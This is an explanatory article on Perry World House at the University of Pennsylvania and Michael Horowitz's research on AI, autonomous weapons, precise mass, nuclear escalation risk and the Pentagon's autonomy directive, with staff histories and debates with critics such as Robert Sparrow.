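# Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania: research and policy work on AI, autonomous weapons and military power

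## The institution, its people and its technology programme

Perry World House is the University of Pennsylvania's centre for global affairs. It opened in September 2016 on the university's Philadelphia campus, and it combines research with conferences, visiting fellowships and student programmes. Many of its subjects, such as climate change and migration, have little to do with artificial intelligence. Its work on AI deals mainly with military power and developed around one scholar, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies how armed forces adopt new technology. Horowitz directs the house, and from 2022 to 2024 he worked at the Pentagon, where he set up and led an office for policy on emerging technologies.

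Horowitz and his colleagues write mostly about machines that take over part of a human operator's work, and a few terms recur. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. Israel's Harpy, for example, circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives into a transmitter when it finds one. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected, as when a pilot picks out an enemy aircraft and fires a missile that steers itself the rest of the way. A decision-support system is software that analyses information and recommends actions, which a human may accept or reject. One example is a program that scans drone footage and proposes possible targets for an officer to review. Both weapon definitions come from Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's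 policy on autonomy in weapon systems, issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023.

### Mission, structure and money

Perry World House's *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2025) describes the house's mission as applying the university's scholarship to urgent problems of international policy and encouraging work on them inside and outside Penn. The house draws on all twelve of Penn's schools. Until 2024 it organised its research under two broad themes, "Global Order" and "Global Shifts". It then set up four programmes, on security, climate, democracy, and global justice and human rights. Horowitz leads the security work, which is the oldest area and includes most of the AI research.

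Richard Perry, a Penn alumnus and trustee, and Lisa Perry gave the money that established the house. Carnegie Corporation of New York, a grant-making foundation, pays for many of its conferences and workshops. Documented funding for technology research includes $250,000 that the alumnus Ted Schlein gave for work on emerging technologies after Horowitz returned from the Pentagon. In February 2026, Longview Philanthropy and PAX sapiens added $385,000 for a two-year project on nuclear competition between the United States and China, including the search for common ground on AI. Horowitz leads the project with the political scientist Fiona Cunningham. According to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Perry World House receives $385,000 grant to research future nuclear landscape* (2026), the funders' consortium considered 472 proposals and backed twelve.

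Those sums pay for a small team. Excluding leadership, the 2021 staff list had nine people, only two of whom were research fellows.

### Horowitz's career and the directorship

William Burke-White, a professor at Penn's law school, was the founding director. Horowitz, who had taught at Penn since 2007, served as associate director from 2015 to 2019 and became interim director in July 2019. Penn's president and provost announced his appointment as director on 25 February 2020, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian, the university's student newspaper. His career since then has alternated between the university and the government, after an earlier year at the Pentagon:

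- 2013: A fellowship from the Council on Foreign Relations, a membership organisation and think tank, placed him in the Pentagon's Force Development Office.
- April 2022: He took leave from Penn to lead the new Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which shaped defence policy on technologies such as AI.
- July 2023: He became deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities.
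- August 2024: He returned to Penn and resumed the directorship on the 14th of the month.

The 2023 post covered more than technology policy. Horowitz (2024) said in *Perry World House Q&A* that he was also responsible for matching the department's forces to its strategy and for AUKUS, the security partnership with Australia and Britain.

It is less clear how much Horowitz contributed to the Pentagon's first rules on autonomous weapons. Colin Kahl, the under secretary of defense who hired him in 2022, credits him with helping to draft one of the department's first directives on the subject during the 2013 fellowship. Kahl's account appears in a profile by Krueger (2025), in *Rules of Engagement*. However, the original policy, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012, the year before the fellowship. Penn Today's *A Penn Professor’s Year at the Pentagon Informs His Teaching*, written soon after his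 return, covers his work on budget cuts, a four-yearly review of defence strategy and drone policy, but does not mention such a directive. Kahl may have had another document in mind, but the evidence does not support naming Horowitz as an author of the original policy. His connection to the 2023 update is clearer, because it came out while he was leading the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office.

Ideas travelled from Penn to Washington partly through Horowitz's long acquaintance with Kahl, who had taught him at a debate camp when Horowitz was fifteen. Kahl told Krueger that Horowitz was the first person who came to mind for the new office, because of his scholarship on military transformations.

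During the leave, LaShawn Jefferson, who had been at the house since it opened, ran it as senior executive director with support from a new faculty council, as Perry World House (2022) announced. Michael Weisberg, a philosopher who works on climate policy, became interim director on 1 September 2023. Marie Harf, a former adviser to Secretary of State John Kerry, joined as executive director in February 2024. Harf still holds that post, and Weisberg is now deputy director.

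Horowitz is also a senior advisor at the consultancy WestExec Advisors and has been a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations since 2021, with a break for government service, according to WestExec's *Michael Horowitz*. Before his leave, he also consulted for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government. These posts make it hard to decide which of his publications belong to Perry World House. When he and a former colleague wrote about the Pentagon's budget process in June 2025, for example, CSET's *Fixing the Pentagon’s Broken Innovation Pipeline* (2025) listed him under the Council on Foreign Relations.

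### The Emerging Technologies and Global Politics Project

The house launched its main programme of technology research in 2020, with Horowitz at its head. The project's web page, Perry World House's *Emerging Technologies and Global Politics Project*, lists four lines of research:

- what makes the public and national security elites willing to adopt new technologies;
- how those technologies affect deterrence and strategic stability, a condition in which rival states have little incentive to strike first or escalate in a crisis;
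- whether confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps such as sharing information or agreeing rules of conduct, can lower the risk of accidental war;
- how general-purpose technologies, which have many uses across the economy and the military as electricity does, change national power.

The page describes the approach as "multi-method", and the publications do use several methods. One paper uses a survey of more than 500 AI researchers about where they want to live and work. Articles on confidence-building measures and military accidents draw on history and theories of international politics. Other pieces are short policy essays, including one in *War on the Rocks* on how little American officials know about AI.

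Some of the project's early work was about intelligence forecasting rather than weapons. For *Keeping Score*, a white paper published in January 2021, the team interviewed current and former officials about how US intelligence agencies make forecasts. It concluded that the agencies would forecast better if they combined their existing methods with pooled probability estimates from many people. A second paper discussed how to build a system for doing this. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, supported the first paper and then gave a second grant.

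Perry World House defines its own output broadly. Its annual report for 2020–21, *Connect Connecting Connected* (2021), includes under the house's "ideas and analysis" a paper on AI and international stability by Horowitz and Paul Scharre that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published. The same list includes a statistical study of the spread of armed drones that Horowitz wrote with two co-authors. Horowitz was director at the time, so the listing is defensible, but counting publications from such lists would overstate what the institution itself commissioned or paid for.

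### From conference to publication

Much of the writing began at events. The clearest example is the Global Order Colloquium of 23 and 24 September 2019, which Perry World House devoted to emerging technologies. Experts submitted written analyses beforehand and met on the first day in four panels, on the state of AI and robotics, international security, global governance, and human rights and democracy. The second day was public, and its speakers included Kerry and the former defense secretary Ash Carter.

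Horowitz moderated the security panel, which raised several themes of the later research. Scharre argued in his written analysis that AI could speed up battle "beyond human decision-making". Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University warned that AI systems make characteristic errors and that an enemy can deceive them. Missy Cummings, an engineer then at Duke University, was more worried about hype, because governments that believe a rival's inflated claims may spend heavily on immature technology and end up less secure. Some panellists thought the United States had to keep its lead despite these risks, but one participant disagreed, saying of the contest with China, "Sometimes it's okay to be number two."

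The human rights panel debated who is responsible when an autonomous system causes harm. One speaker said a person is always responsible, because the owner of a pet tiger cannot blame the tiger, and with AI "we have designed the tiger". Another thought a better comparison was a river polluted by several factories, each of which owes a share of the damages, and the panel leaned towards this view.

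Perry World House also surveyed 22 of the participants and published the results in *How Emerging Technologies Are Rewiring the Global Order* (2019). The report's text and charts do not always match, so the results need careful handling.

| Survey item | Text | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| AI likely to have a significant impact on the global order within 25 years | 82% | 81% |
| Global order weaker than five years earlier | 86% | 86% |
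| Arms race over military AI likely within 15 years | nearly 88% | 95% |
| China likely to overtake the US in AI research within 15 years | over two-thirds | 72% |
| AI creates more potential for competition than cooperation | 86% | 86% |
| Transparency, safety and regulation more pressing than a competitive edge | a majority | 45% |

The one-point gap in the first row is rounding. The arms-race figure of 88 per cent contains an error somewhere, because nineteen out of 22 people would be 86 per cent and twenty would be 91. The last row matters most, because the text and the chart show opposite results for what experts thought states should put first. With 22 people, a split of 55 to 45 per cent means twelve against ten, a difference of two respondents.

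Even the consistent figures come from a small group of invited guests, in which each person counts for about 4.5 percentage points. The "pre-colloquium" survey also stayed open until 14 October, three weeks after the colloquium, so some people may have answered after hearing the discussion. The results are a fair record of the group's mood, which was pessimistic about competition but fairly relaxed about catastrophe. Respondents set an "AI Doomsday Clock", on which midnight meant a global disaster, to an average of about 2:45 in the afternoon, though one chose two minutes to midnight.

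The colloquium also led to a roundtable of articles by panellists in the *Texas National Security Review*. Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Christian Ruhl, who managed the Global Order programme, chaired it. Casey Mahoney, a doctoral student who co-wrote the colloquium report, later wrote an article with Horowitz and Kahn on confidence-building measures for military AI, published in the journal *Orbis*. Horowitz, describing his own work, has since said that an article which grew out of a Perry World House workshop was one inspiration for the Political Declaration, the non-binding statement on responsible military use of AI that the United States launched in 2023.

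Six years later the house returned to the subject with a conference on AI governance and international politics, on 6 and 7 October 2025. Perry World House (2025) lists the topics as competition between the United States and China, military uses of AI, artificial general intelligence and the prospects for cooperation. Both keynote speakers had taken part in the 2019 event. Amandeep Singh Gill, who spoke as the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, had been a panellist, and Vijay Kumar, Penn's dean of engineering, had moderated a panel. Participants saw deep obstacles to cooperation and discussed whether it could start from a shared interest in preventing accidents, which is close to the project's original argument for confidence-building measures. This time a publication preceded the conference. The house and the RAND Corporation had released a volume of articles on the race for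 artificial general intelligence in September.

### Staff moves and neighbouring institutes

Lauren Kahn's career is the best-documented example of a move from Perry World House into government. As a Penn undergraduate, she researched precision weapons as an assistant to Horowitz. After graduating in 2019, she became a research fellow at Perry World House and helped launch the technology project. She then moved to the Council on Foreign Relations and later to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank. Along the way, she earned a master's degree in computer and information technology from Penn.

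CSET's *Lauren Kahn*, her official biography, records that she was assigned to the Defense Department as a policy analyst in the office of the deputy assistant secretary for force development and emerging capabilities, the post Horowitz held until 2024. CSET lent her to the department under a federal staff-exchange scheme. A later biography on LLRX, a site that republishes articles, describes the assignment as past and says she worked on national and international AI policies and norms.

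Other people also moved between Perry World House and government. Erin Simpson was a visiting fellow until March 2022 and became a senior advisor on industrial policy at the Defense Department. Bonnie Jenkins, another former visiting fellow, became under secretary of state for arms control and presented the Political Declaration at The Hague in February 2023. The visiting fellows of 2024–25 included Radha Plumb, formerly the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, and Sasha Baker, formerly Horowitz's direct superior there. Many visitors had held senior posts before coming to Penn, so their later appointments are better evidence of the house's access to officials than of its influence on them.

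Individuals also link Perry World House to other research institutes. At CNAS they include Scharre, a colloquium panellist and co-author, and the chief executive, Richard Fontaine, a visiting fellow in 2024–25. At CSET the main link is Kahn, who still writes with Horowitz. The connection with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, dates from the survey of AI researchers' migration plans, which Horowitz wrote with Remco Zwetsloot, Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and Allan Dafoe. The partner institution was Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which then housed the centre under Dafoe's direction.

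## How AI changes military power and the risk of war

Horowitz's work on AI grew out of an older question about why some armed forces make good use of a new technology while others with the same access to it do not. His book *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) answers with adoption capacity theory, which holds that who adopts a military innovation depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. The money required depends on the price of the hardware and on whether the underlying technology is commercial or purely military. The organisational change required depends on how far the innovation disrupts what a military sees as its main task and threatens the people at the top, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

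High hardware costs slow the spread of an innovation and help rich states keep their lead. Innovations that require major organisational change are more likely to shift power, because the strongest militaries are often unwilling to change. The aircraft carrier is Horowitz's standard example. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918, but its officers had built their careers on battleships and used carriers mainly to launch spotter planes. The American and Japanese navies were less committed to the battleship and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union later tried for decades to copy carrier warfare and failed, because coordinating the ship, its aircraft and the rest of a fleet is very difficult.

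### AI as a general-purpose technology

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) applied the theory to narrow AI, meaning systems built for one constrained task. He classed AI as a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. It can steer a vehicle, sort drone footage or help a commander coordinate a battle. A remotely piloted Reaper drone and an autonomous version would look identical from outside because they would differ only in their software.

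How long a first mover keeps its advantage depends on where the useful military software comes from. If it derives from commercial AI, companies will spread it and rivals will copy it quickly, so an early lead will not last. Competition would then involve many countries, as it did in steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century, and militaries with systems of similar quality might go back to competing on numbers. However, some of the most important uses, such as software that manages a whole battle, have no obvious civilian equivalent, and military systems also need protection against hacking and deception. If these specialized needs matter most, copying will be hard and the advantage will stay with a few powers such as the United States and China. Computing costs matter in both cases, because training an advanced model takes expensive hardware while running it takes much less.

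Established militaries will accept some uses of AI more readily than others. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone video, was comparatively easy to adopt because it threatened nobody's status. Swarms of cheap aircraft would threaten the status of the pilots who lead an air force. Horowitz saw this kind of resistance in the US Navy's decision to buy a drone that refuels crewed jets instead of developing a stealthy armed drone from its X-47B prototype.

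The theory is more useful for identifying what to watch than for forecasting. Horowitz did not commit to either account of how AI would spread. He also conceded that arguments about a military's openness to innovation can become circular, because it is hard to measure whether an organisation can adopt an innovation until it has tried.

### Precise mass and the war in Ukraine

In the 2018 article, Horowitz suggested that AI might "bring quantity back into the equation". He developed the point with evidence from the war in Ukraine, and in 2024 he gave the name "precise mass" to the use of accurate weapons that are cheap enough to field in large numbers. For about fifty years, the United States had bought fewer and better weapons, on the theory that accuracy could replace numbers. Commercial electronics and cheaper manufacturing have since made accurate weapons affordable for many states and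 armed groups, so a military no longer has to choose between accuracy and numbers. By 2020, other analysts had described a similar shift, which they called "mass precision".

By 2024, Ukraine and Russia were each using, and sometimes losing, thousands of drones a week. A small Ukrainian surveillance drone cost a few hundred dollars, and one that could strike targets more than 500 miles away cost up to $30,000. The number of drones also compensated for some of Ukraine's most advanced American weapons, which Russian jamming had made less effective. ChinaTalk's *Trump's Pivot to Putin*, an interview with Horowitz and Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, put the hit rate of Ukraine's low-cost precision systems above 80 per cent. However, many of these drones have a human pilot, so their success is better evidence that low-cost weapons can be accurate than that AI is effective.

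Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024 shows that defence can cost far more than attack. Iran fired more than 300 attack drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. Horowitz cites an estimate that the attack cost $80 million and the defence $1 billion, which averages about $270,000 for each weapon fired and $3.3 million to defend against it. An Iranian-designed Shahed-136 drone costs between $10,000 and $50,000, so $3.3 million would buy at least 65 of them. This comparison overstates the gap for drones alone, because ballistic missiles need the most expensive interceptors. It also leaves out the value of what the defence protected. Spending $3 million to protect an air base is sensible, but few countries could keep doing it for months.

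Some doubt that any of this amounts to a revolution. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, blames Western cultural bias for the belief that machines rather than masses of people will decide future wars. It predicts that unmanned systems will make wars easier to start and harder to finish, without improving precision or lowering costs.

Horowitz partly agrees. He thinks cheap drones add to tanks and artillery without making them obsolete, and he expects long wars, which is one reason he wants large stocks of inexpensive weapons. But he insists that the character of war, meaning the dominant way of fighting at a given time, has changed. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, he says the fighting in Ukraine, in the Red Sea and between Israel and Iran shows this "definitively". The price figures support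 him on the cost of an individual attack, but they do not show that wars as a whole become cheaper, and the length of the war in Ukraine favours the sceptics on that point.

### The case for faster adoption

A slow bureaucracy is a military weakness if how well a military is organised determines how much it benefits from technology. According to CSET's summary, Horowitz and Kahn argued in *The National Interest* in June 2025 that an outdated budget process stops the Pentagon from adopting and expanding new technology quickly enough to deter growing threats. They also wrote with Joshua Schwartz in *Foreign Affairs* that drone operations by Ukraine and Israel marked a turning point.

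In a 2026 podcast interview for Texas National Security Review, *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, Horowitz said that far more American military innovation moves too slowly than too quickly. He also said that critics often mistake experiments and prototypes for evidence of danger when they are "the system working". He wants the Pentagon to "hit the accelerator" on uses of AI that have proved effective.

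By then, the Pentagon had already set out to adopt AI faster. Its January 2026 AI strategy, described in War on the Rocks, requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable ones available, within 30 days of their release. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by law. But Fortune (2026) reported in June that fewer than half of the department's employees were using AI, and that it was unclear whether the work they produced with it was any good. In a Carnegie Endowment paper that uses autonomous drones as a case study, a former Army aviation officer also expects various barriers to slow the military's adoption of AI. This is roughly what adoption capacity theory predicts, since access to the technology has grown much faster than people have changed how they work.

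### Replicator and its successors

Replicator was the Pentagon's most prominent attempt to buy precise mass. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, launched it in 2023, aiming to field many thousands of "attritable" autonomous systems (cheap enough to lose) by August 2025. The first purchases included the Switchblade 600 attack drone and uncrewed boats. *Pentagon begins awarding contracts for next round of Replicator* (Albon, 2024) reported that the department had awarded contracts for 30 hardware and software efforts by August 2024. A second phase turned to defence against small drones (Albon, 2024, *Small-drone defense is next in Pentagon's Replicator buying push*).

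Hicks said in 2024 that the programme was on track, but by January 2025 its future was in doubt, according to *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Robertson, 2025). Neither her assurance nor the number of contracts shows how many systems reached military units by the deadline. Horowitz's role is also unclear. He held a senior post covering emerging capabilities during the programme's first year and praised the programme in print after leaving, but neither fact establishes that he designed or ran it.

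The second Trump administration has pursued the same aim on a larger scale. In July 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). By early November, the manager's office had delivered more than 25,000 drones and counter-drone systems to US forces in the Middle East, according to Seapower Magazine (2026). This figure can't be compared directly with Replicator's target, because it includes defensive equipment and Replicator's planners had China in mind. A separate competition, the Drone Dominance Program, led to plans to buy about 60,000 more drones (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*).

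On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. His reasoning resembled adoption capacity theory. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Ukraine's lesson is "not that one type of drone wins wars" but that a military needs a system built to adapt. The plan includes new career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare. Horowitz had argued in 2018 that AI would require changes to recruitment and promotion, because officers need to be able to rise by mastering a new way of fighting.

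The Autonomous Warfare Command does not yet exist. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials must consult Congress on its powers by the end of December and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. They aim for an initial capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

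### How AI could cause escalation

AI attracts militaries partly because of its speed, which is also what worries Horowitz most about AI's effect on crises. He addressed the problem in *When Speed Kills* (2019), an article on autonomous weapons and deterrence, and in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), written with Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green. He returns to it with a broader theory in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026).

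A government that fears losing a fast conventional war before it can react may adopt riskier nuclear policies. It might choose launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. It might also authorise local commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. In the interview, Horowitz distinguished an autonomous aircraft that flies a mission assigned by a person from software that picks the targets and weapons for an entire campaign. People still supervise the aircraft's mission, but the campaign software could replace their judgement.

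AI could also make a country afraid of losing its ability to retaliate. Drones and image-recognition software might track mobile missile launchers, and networks of undersea sensors might follow submarines. Leaders who believed an enemy could find and destroy these forces would have a reason to strike first in a crisis. Horowitz doubts the technology is close to this. Launchers move between detection and attack, an attacker would need to hit all of them at once, and small underwater vehicles lack the power and communications to follow submarines reliably. But fear of this capability can be dangerous before it exists because, as he noted in 2018, software is harder to observe than a new aircraft carrier, so rivals tend to assume the worst about each other's progress.

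Accidents are another risk, especially in early warning. In 1983, a Soviet system falsely reported an American missile attack, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a malfunction. An AI system doing this job would have to learn from simulated attacks, because no large set of real ones exists, and an enemy might deceive it. A government that trusted the system too much might remove the officer, or the officer might defer to it. Horowitz replies that human operators also train on simulations and make mistakes, so the AI should be compared with how well people did the job before.

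Finally, states could automate the nuclear forces themselves. The Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system meant to pass launch authority to local commanders if an attack left the leadership unable to give orders, although accounts differ on how it worked. Russia is developing Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a nuclear weapon. Such weapons could make retaliation more certain by staying at sea for long periods, but no one would be on board to catch an error.

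Horowitz thinks most governments will avoid the worst of these choices. Leaders want to keep control in a crisis, and Britain, China, France and the United States have all endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. He also argues that militaries test their systems and do not field ones that fail. That argument has been weaker since January 2026, when the Pentagon created a board that can waive some testing requirements.

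The 2026 article mainly adds an account of how the danger changes over time. People often trust a new technology more than it deserves, and AI poses the greatest nuclear risk during this period. Disappointment or accidents may then make people trust it too little, so that a military ignores a system that could have exposed a false alarm. With experience, trust comes to match performance. Horowitz presents this as a conceptual model and says there is too little evidence to test it in nuclear forces.

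Horowitz argues that how much risk a country will take depends on its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A country confident of retaliating can wait, however fast its enemy moves. North Korea lacks that confidence, so it has more reason to automate. Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons fits the argument, though Horowitz also offers another explanation, that autocrats distrust their own officers and may welcome machines that make them less dependent on those officers.

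Little of this reverses his earlier position. In 2019, he, Scharre and Velez-Green had already argued that fear of losing the ability to launch a second strike would make risky automation more likely, and he traces his relatively relaxed view of escalation to a forecasting project from about a decade ago. He now pays more attention to timing, which lets him accept both the pessimistic and the optimistic case at different stages.

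In the interview, Horowitz also raised the most serious problem with his own argument, which is that Russia and China have long worried that an American first strike could disable their forces. If only the United States, and perhaps Britain and France, feels secure, the dangerous incentives apply to most other nuclear powers, not just a few weak ones. He added that many small uses of AI, each fairly reliable, might interact in ways nobody can measure.

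### The race for artificial general intelligence

Horowitz argues against treating AI like nuclear weapons because he sees it as a general-purpose technology. Governments built nuclear weapons for themselves and for one purpose, whereas AI has many uses, private companies lead its development, and software spreads. A race makes sense only if it has a finish line, and in 2018 he wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to handle a broad range of tasks, would provide one only if the winner could lock in its lead before others caught up. He thought this unlikely. In 2025, he and Kahn published the *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*.

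*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) offers a wider range of views in papers that Perry World House commissioned with RAND. Horowitz co-edited the volume, but the arguments are the contributors' own. Sarah Kreps sees the danger in the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge each other, so she argues that a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage considers speed itself the problem because competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. He expected AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027.

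James Fearon doubts that AGI would end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. Nobody could rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys or move its forces unpredictably. He worries more about individuals and small groups gaining access to weapons of mass destruction. Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so even a false belief that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage could provoke an attack on its AI facilities.

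Kreps's proposal depends on openness, and Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why openness is difficult. Civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's economic and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems recognisable, for instance through distinct hardware. Horowitz is also sceptical of verification, since he does not expect states to let foreigners examine their nuclear software. Without some answer to this problem, a faster race would probably preserve the uncertainty that Kreps wants to cut short.

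### Narrow theory, general systems

AI in 2026 is no longer narrow in the sense Horowitz used in 2018. His 2026 article also focuses on systems for specific tasks, and it cites a 2017 survey in which the average researcher expected it to be about 45 years before AI could conduct mathematical research. AI systems already do this, so such forecasts are a poor guide to how long militaries have to adapt.

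Much of the theory still holds after the change. The Pentagon now relies on commercial companies for its most capable general models, including for classified work. Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* reports that the companies agreed to "lawful operational use" of their technology. This reliance resembles Horowitz's commercial scenario, although the cost of training such models still limits who can build them. Specialised systems also remain important. Horowitz notes that a chatbot trained on the internet will not detect a Russian missile launch any faster, because that task needs its own data.

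The theory is weaker where AI affects adoption itself. It assumes that organisational change is slow work done by people, but a general system that can write software, plan operations and train staff could do some of that work. If such a system could also speed up AI research, the leader might pull further ahead instead of being copied, a possibility Horowitz considered unlikely in 2018.

In his model of trust, operators learn a system's limits through experience, but a rule that brings in new models within 30 days of release gives them little time to do so. Some may have to start using a new model before they have learned when to doubt the current one.

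## Autonomous weapons: the ethical debate and the rules

A commander who does not know when to doubt a weapon may also be unable to take responsibility for what it does. This is one of three objections to autonomous weapons that Horowitz (2016) examined in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*. The others are that machines cannot comply with the laws of war and that letting them decide whom to kill violates human dignity. Horowitz argued that the force of each objection depends on the kind of system:

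- **Munitions**, such as the Harpy, which a person launches towards a likely target.
- **Platforms**, such as a hypothetical Reaper drone that could roam, choose targets and fire its own missiles.
- **Operational systems**, meaning software that would plan a campaign, direct people and machines to carry it out, and perhaps decide whether to fight at all.

In 2016 there were no autonomous operational systems and few autonomous platforms. The main ones were the rapid-firing guns that protect ships and bases. An operator can switch these guns to an automatic mode if missiles arrive too quickly for the crew to handle, and can switch that mode off again.

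### Horowitz's answers to the objections

The laws of war require soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians. Critics doubt that software could recognise, for example, a fighter who is about to surrender. They also fear that rival states' algorithms might interact unpredictably, as trading programs did in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Horowitz replied that human soldiers kill civilians out of rage, revenge and fatigue, and that militaries have little reason to field weapons they cannot predict. A Harpy will destroy a radar whether it is on a school roof or a military base, but the weapon is simple, and the person who launches it can judge the risk. He was more worried about drones that patrol for insurgents, because they would rely much more on software to distinguish combatants from civilians.

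The accountability objection concerns cases in which nobody seems to be at fault. If a robot clearing a building kills civilians, the programmer may never have imagined the situation and the commander may have had no way to foresee it. Horowitz proposed treating the machine as a tool and holding the commander responsible, as militaries already do for crimes by a commander's unit. Commanders would then have a strong reason to use only systems they trusted. He conceded that holding them responsible could be unfair when a machine malfunctions. He pointed out that nobody was held personally accountable when an American Patriot battery shot down allied aircraft in 2003. That example shows that critics hold autonomous weapons to a higher standard than existing ones, but it also supports their fear that nobody will be held responsible when an automated system fails.

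Critics who object on grounds of dignity argue that only a person who understands what killing means may decide to kill. Horowitz thought this romanticised war, since killing in war has been impersonal and industrial in scale since at least the nineteenth century. But he took the objection more seriously for platforms. In one of his examples, a successor to the Harpy could check whether a radar stood on a hospital. This would spare more civilians, but the machine would then be making the targeting decision. He thought all three objections were strongest against operational systems, where he saw a "real and significant risk" that people would stop feeling responsible for the deaths they caused.

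In a March 2026 interview with Jordan Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz sounded more confident than he had ten years earlier. He called the ethical arguments "not that persuasive" where a human remains responsible and the weapon hits its target more reliably than a tired soldier would. This claim is narrower than it sounds because it assumes that the accountability problem has been solved, and he did not return to the harder dignity cases he had left open in 2016. He still worries most that senior leaders might rely too heavily on software that recommends courses of action.

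### The case for a ban

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, offers one of the strongest replies because it does not depend on machines making more mistakes than people. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he argues that the laws of war rest on respect for the enemy's humanity. Respect is a relationship between people, and he thinks it is missing when a machine picks the target. He concedes that the case for calling these weapons evil in themselves is weaker than some critics claim, but considers it strong enough to support a ban.

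Sparrow objects to some weapons that pick their own targets more than others. In a 2026 Jacobin interview, *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here*, he said it was hard to worry much about a modern anti-tank mine that can tell a tank from a tractor. The New York Times had reported that a Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in the summer of 2026 was fully autonomous, but Sparrow was unsure. The drone homed in on propane tanks, but a person had chosen which petrol station to send it towards. Horowitz would probably analyse the case similarly.

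Human Rights Watch (2023), a campaigning organisation, made the more practical objection that the Pentagon's policy does nothing to stop autonomous weapons from spreading. Even a careful American review process places no limits on Russia, China or Iran, and only an international agreement could do so.

Some of this dispute is about facts. Horowitz expects militaries to hold back unreliable weapons and commanders to answer for the ones they use, and his opponents expect neither. Schneider asked him what use the rules would be if a defense secretary ignored the law. Horowitz replied that anyone who expected this should refuse to work with the Pentagon on anything, because the problem would not be specific to autonomous weapons. The reply is logically sound, but his defense of these weapons assumes that the Pentagon follows its rules.

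The rest of the dispute is about values. If tests proved that a machine killed fewer civilians than soldiers did, most of Horowitz's reservations about it would disappear, but Sparrow's would not.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) does not ban autonomous weapons. It classifies weapons by whether an operator has selected the targets, and it requires senior officials to approve some of them. A weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself counts as autonomous even if a person supervises it and can stop it. The directive does not cover mines, unarmed vehicles or cyber capabilities.

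The directive's central rule is that every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. A person has to assess the situation and decide to use the weapon, which can then operate by itself without a person approving each strike, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 update, notes that the popular phrase "human in the loop" did not appear anywhere in Pentagon policy. Horowitz adds that the directive governs how the department develops and fields weapons, while the law of war and separate rules on the use of force govern the decision to fire.

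Suppose the Army wants a loitering munition that carries a library of tank images, flies to an area, searches it and attacks the first vehicle that matches. It cannot be recalled after launch. The directive would apply as follows:

1. **Classification.** The operator has chosen an area and a model of tank. A particular formation of tanks would count as a "specific target group", but a model of tank does not, so the munition is autonomous. If the operator had picked out one tank and the munition merely kept chasing it after jamming cut the link, it would be semi-autonomous. A munition with both modes needs review.
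2. **Exemptions.** Autonomous weapons can skip senior review if they are operator-supervised and defend crewed bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by missiles or other objects. Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles can also skip it, as can those that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. An unsupervised munition that hunts tanks fits none of these exemptions.
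3. **Review before development.** Two under secretaries, for policy and for research and engineering, must approve the project together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design limits where and for how long the munition can attack, and that it accounts for the risk to anyone who is not a target. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.
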